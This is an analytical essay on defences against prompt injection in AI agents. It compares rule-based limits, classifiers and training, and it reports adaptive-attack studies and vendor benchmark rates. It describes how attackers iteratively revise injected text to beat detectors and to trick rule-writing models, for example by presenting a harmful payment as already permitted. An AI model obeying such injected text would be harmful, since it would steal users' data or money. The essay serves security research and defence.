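By Wang and colleagues' count, 34 of 41 published defences can't handle tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. They built a benchmark of such tasks, AgentPI, and used it to test several defences with GPT-4o-mini. One of these, Progent, checks each tool call against a set of rules. It stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool, but with Progent in place the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even when nobody attacked it. Progent also did little against text that changed a value or fact the agent's decision depended on, because the rules allowed the resulting call.

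Wang and colleagues didn't run CaMeL or FIDES on AgentPI, but SPA's losses on AgentDojo have a similar cause. Girrens and Wang attribute the losses mainly to rejected plans in which outside data would have influenced a sensitive action, and they note that many legitimate tasks require such influence.

Defenders of these designs reply that developers can make narrow exceptions, such as accepting an amount from the approvals log. Costa and colleagues suggest that software could trust a sender's address if the mail server has authenticated it, while still treating the message as untrusted. An assistant could then accept a password reset link only from an approved address. But developers have to maintain each exception, and mistakes can be dangerous. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, trusts any data that somebody forgot to label.

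The software can also ask the user to approve an action, as CaMeL can when the agent tries to write to an unknown address. Dongol shows that the user has to approve the exact action. If Alice approves sending one email without specifying the message or recipient, an injected command can use her approval to send private data before her own reply goes out, and the software then blocks her reply. Approving the exact message and recipient prevents an injected command from sending anything else. Even then, people get tired of approval requests. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that actions are harder to review by voice, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

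Policies written for each task can be less restrictive than one rule for the whole company. The policy for a refund request could permit one payment to one employee and nothing else. Few users will write such rules themselves. Willison says that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's system of access rules. Systems such as Conseca therefore generate a policy for each request, in Conseca's case from trusted information only. Progent can have a language model write the rules and update them during the task. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. However, a model that updates the rules after reading untrusted text can itself be deceived, and the next section covers tests of that weakness.

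For refunds, an exception for the log seems the best of these options. The company needs the log for its accounts anyway, and a person can handle the few approvals missing from it. The objection is stronger for an agent whose job is to follow other people's instructions. An agent that installs software from a guide on the web, for example, has no log that shows which steps in the guide are legitimate.

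### Use in real products

There is little public evidence that companies use full information-flow control in their products. Simpler limits are more common. In his trifecta post, Willison lists data leaks that researchers found in products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The model may remain as easy to deceive, but stolen data can no longer get out that way. These fixes don't protect people who connect tools from different suppliers themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination.

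Some products also offer a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and systems an agent can reach. According to *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, the agent program OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, but users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation calls the container "not a perfect security boundary". Another program, nono, is meant for developers who run agents on their own machines. It has the operating system block access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory, and the model can't override these limits.

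A sandbox can keep a hijacked agent away from the rest of a computer, but it doesn't check how the agent uses the tools it still has. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes, an agent that may send email can still leak secrets in a normal-looking message. A refund assistant in a sandbox still needs its payment tool, so the company has to limit payments separately.

The work needed to install a defense may also slow its adoption. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. Progent can check an agent's tool calls without changes to the agent, so it is easier to add to a product already in use.

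## What tests against adapting attackers show

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the text until it works. Supporters of detectors and training expect their defences to stay mostly effective against such an attacker, while supporters of outside limits expect only fixed rules to hold. They also disagree about how low the success rate has to be before a company can rely on a defence.

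### Twelve defences and attackers who knew them

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, testing ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose for each defence the attack it thought most likely to work.

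All the attacks follow the same cycle, in which the attacker tries texts, scores the results, keeps the best texts and revises them. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and had 32 sessions of five attempts at each case, learning from its scores between sessions. In another, a search program kept a collection of promising texts and had a language model improve them. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however much computing it took.

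The study also included a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges were based on AgentDojo, and participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls before revising their text and trying again. The table gives the automated results for the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
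| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classify the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task | 95% |

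AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The defences faced different tests, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. The rates in those rows are for attackers who could try many texts on each case. An attacker who sent a single email would succeed far less often.

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office rules. Nasr and colleagues think the classifiers could not flag them without also flagging much more of the honest text. The limit on detectors predicts this trade-off when attacks resemble honest messages. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either.

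The contest's participants beat every challenge. On a subset that the search program also attacked, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. The comparison favours the participants because one success by any of several hundred people was enough.

The search program had an advantage over a fraudster who emails a company, because it received each classifier's confidence score. But the fraudster can download an open classifier such as Prompt Guard and practise on his own copy. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases even without information about how the defence worked.

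Attackers in a Microsoft contest also got less feedback, because they couldn't read the model's output. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the results showed attackers don't always need to. The second-placed team, from the security company Trend Micro, still solved 36 levels. Its members said their experience of building injection detectors had given them an early advantage.

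Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result in a test of fewer defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Most injections researchers have found on the live web are unsophisticated. A detector's score against fixed attacks may therefore predict reasonably well how it handles today's web pages, but it is a poor guide to how it handles an attacker who targets a particular company.

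Newer training methods have done better. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image classifiers, that training gives real robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model learns. Persistent attackers succeeded in at most 10% of cases against SecPO, which trains on attacks from such a search, and against PIPETTE. But each defence's developers ran these tests themselves and chose the attack tools. A sceptic should reconsider if neither an outside team that knows the defence nor several hundred paid contestants can raise the success rate above a few per cent while the agent still does its normal work.

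### Attacks that a model learns to write

Expert attackers are expensive, so the threat also depends on how much of their work a program can do. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write injections. Their tool, AutoInject, tests up to 260 texts on each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

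Nearly all of AutoInject's early attempts fail, which would normally leave it nothing to learn from. It therefore has a second language model compare each new attempt with the best so far and estimate which came closer to working. The table compares AutoInject with the most successful of six fixed templates from AgentDojo.

| Model under attack | Best fixed template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
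| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |

All four models are more than a year old, and the Claude model also had a commercial filter in front of it. AutoInject got many attempts in the comparison, while each template got only one. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Chen and colleagues tested a version of AutoInject against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks that generated texts without learning or comparisons and kept the best. It succeeded in 17.4% of cases and the full version in 36.6%, so learning roughly doubled the success rate against this model.

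Victims may not notice such an attack, because the agent can still finish the user's task. AutoInject also earned a reward when this happened, and GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack and 80% without one. The attacker can only give that reward if he knows whether the user's task succeeded, so he would normally have to practise on his own copy of the agent. Texts developed on one model worked unevenly on others. With a fixed goal, texts developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded in 45% of banking cases against GPT-4o-mini but in fewer than 3% against two Gemini models.

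AutoInject also shows how much a defence's score depends on the attacker. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, fixed templates succeeded in 0% to 3% of a set of hard AgentDojo cases, while AutoInject succeeded in 21.9%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 cases and seven successes for AutoInject, so its true success rate could be between about 11% and 39%. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, using different cases and an attacker who could see the agent's full output. A customer could not have predicted either result from the 2% success rate in the fixed test.

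Claude Haiku 4.5 often asked for clarification instead of acting, which AgentDojo can't handle because it is designed for agents that act at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to ask before sensitive actions could itself be a defence. For the refund assistant, this would mean having a person confirm payments, with the drawbacks described earlier.

Contests also supply material for automated attacks. In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a large public competition in indirect injection. Their team included researchers from the security company Gray Swan, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American government institutes that test AI. *IterInject*, by Chen and colleagues, started from 27 attack strategies that Dziemian and Lin's team had drawn from contestants' entries, then revised its attack texts based on how each attempt failed.

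On one benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded against four models in at most 3.6% of cases, while *IterInject* succeeded in 33% to 90%. Its largest improvement on AgentDojo was much smaller, from 32.9% to 47.8%. It also hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five of nine targets. But the agent was running on MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model, so this is evidence about the software around the model rather than about Claude.

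### One per cent, a hundred times

We saw earlier that 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula can overstate the danger, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose one of an agent's 100 tasks can be hijacked by any injection and the other 99 by none. The average success rate per attempt is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at every task the attacker has still hijacked only one. For independent attempts, the formula with the average p therefore gives an upper limit. An attacker who learns from failures to make better attempts can exceed this limit.

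Researchers who publish an attack success rate must state whether it counts attempts or attacked tasks. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten tasks and ten attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The share of tasks hijacked could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten successes came on the same task, to 100%, if each came on a different task.

Anthropic has published rates for different numbers of attempts, so the formula can be compared with results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The figures for the two newest models come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as reported in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Space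 Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

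The measured rates are all below the prediction, which suggests that some cases resisted every attack in the test while others failed early. The rates still rise substantially with repeated attempts. The setting matters as much as the number of attempts, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

An attacker can also spread his attempts over many victims. If he sends one email to each of 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, he hijacks 20 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This assumes his email is as effective as the average attack in the benchmark, and one he has tested in advance may be much more effective.

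### Scores for current models

The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 allow a comparison between developers because the same benchmark covered all the models. The benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
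| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce the success of familiar kinds of attack, and that some developers have reduced it more than others. Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result, although an outside company developed the benchmark. A test with 1,130 attacks also can't measure what someone could achieve by spending several weeks revising attacks against Opus 5.

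In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model can thus become better at ignoring injected commands while becoming more willing to believe someone who claims to have permission, which is the more important weakness for the refund assistant. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, an attacker who kept revising such false claims succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

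Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Space Lab reports that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without additional safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards look for injections in what Claude reads and check risky actions before Claude carries them out. The 3.70% is probably a share of attempts, not scenarios, because four hijacked scenarios out of 129 would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%.

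Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and the test covered only the attacks that Anthropic tried. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* nevertheless draws a hopeful conclusion from this result. The safeguards had been much less effective for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where they reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

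Comparisons based on different tests are unreliable because one company's lower figure may only reflect an easier test. VentureBeat compared what four developers published in spring 2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results from Gray Swan's benchmark and attack tool and from its own browser test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report. Meta published open models and safety tools but no card for a closed model.

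Even scores from the same tester are not always comparable over time. According to *Gray Swan*, a reference page about the company, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in an earlier 19-scenario benchmark. The drop in attack success from 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 is probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

LivePI is another injection benchmark. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so a company doesn't necessarily give up resistance to injection by choosing an open-weight model.

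Someone who considers these rates too high to rely on should change their mind if the rate stays near zero after hundreds of attempts by attackers who adapt to the model and whose attacks include plausible false claims. An optimist should worry if a contest against Opus 5 or a later model produces a single text that works on most tasks, since an attacker could then reuse it widely.

### Whether outside limits hold

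No wording can change a fixed rule, so an adapting attacker has to look for a harmful action that the rules allow or a part of the system that still depends on a model's judgement.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack on the language model that updates its rules. The attack presented the harmful action to that model as a necessary step that was already permitted. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They ran the test three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments.

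| Measure | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack succeeds, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack succeeds, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack succeeds, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording, which was meant for the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In banking, the adaptive attack did better. They attribute this to random variation, but the difference is larger than the standard deviation they report for either figure. All three runs used the same 24 tasks, so the result is repeatable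 but may not hold for other tasks.

Progent's drawbacks varied between environments. In banking, it stopped most attacks without reducing the number of user tasks completed. In the workspace tests, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%. It also made about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task. A company would want to know how vulnerable its agent is before accepting these drawbacks.

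Progent's designers had already tested adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules. Narisetty and colleagues report that the designers used GPT-4o and simulated a careless user who approved every change. Attacks succeeded in about 0.5% to 4.2% of cases, and the agent remained useful. The two studies' security results agree, but their results on usefulness differ, possibly because a 7-billion-parameter model writes worse rules than GPT-4o.

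*IterInject* tested four optional AgentDojo defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One was a tool filter, which narrows the choice of tools before the agent reads outside text. With this filter, fixed attacks and the *IterInject* attack each succeeded in 0.4% of cases, compared with 32.9% and 47.8% respectively without a defence. With a text classifier, the *IterInject* attack succeeded in 4.1% of cases.

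However, Chen and colleagues appear to have developed these attacks against the undefended agent and only then turned the defences on. Nasr and colleagues got past a similar classifier in more than 90% of cases by letting the attacker practise against it. The classifier's 4.1% is therefore no evidence that it would resist an adaptive attack. The filter's 0.4% is somewhat better evidence, because an attacker can't use a tool the agent no longer has. The attacker can still misuse a tool the task needs, such as the refund assistant's payment tool.

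New agents also need new rules. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared its defence with Progent using ready-made rules for the four standard AgentDojo agents, but needed handwritten rules for three AgentDyn agents, which handle GitHub projects, everyday tasks and shopping. A company with dozens of different agents would have to do this work for each one, and could make a mistake each time.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr exclude designs such as CaMeL from their attack because rewording an injection can't add a step to a fixed plan. An adaptive attacker could still exploit the weaknesses described earlier, such as false values, indirect leaks and careless approvals. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test that combines such methods with an automated search and measures how often the defence prompts the user for approval.

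They want the next experiment to test attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. If such attacks often caused serious losses under well-written rules, supporters of outside limits would have to become much less confident in them. Defenders of detection should be equally impressed by outside limits if strong attackers failed against several systems that use them and the agents still completed nearly all their normal tasks. The evidence so far comes mostly from one system and a weak attack.

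### What developers and public bodies conclude

OpenAI expects some attacks to succeed and wants to limit the harm they can do. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI observed in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective real attacks increasingly look less like crude commands and more like social engineering, the deception of people. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

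Anthropic differs from OpenAI mainly in emphasis, putting more weight on the progress of its models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic still adds safeguards around the model, and The Space Lab notes that the company has repeatedly described prompt injection as an active security problem.

Google works on both detecting prompt injection and limiting its effects. It sells Model Armor, one of the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Its DeepMind researchers helped with that attack and also designed CaMeL.

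According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, points out that an attacker can also inject a model whose job is to screen for injections. This is a good reason not to rely on such a screen alone to stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment.

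Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The theorems on filters are narrower than his first statement, since each depends on assumptions that a particular product may not meet. The argument about identical observations supports that statement more directly, but only for claims that the agent can't check. The benchmark results for Opus 5 support his second statement.

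A low benchmark score is not enough, under any of these positions, to justify letting an agent make large payments alone. Records from real use could justify more trust. If developers published the total number of agent sessions, how many of them attackers had hijacked, and how much money the victims had lost, a company could compare those losses with the cost of stricter limits. A low loss rate would be convincing only if it continued after criminals had a strong financial reason to attack.
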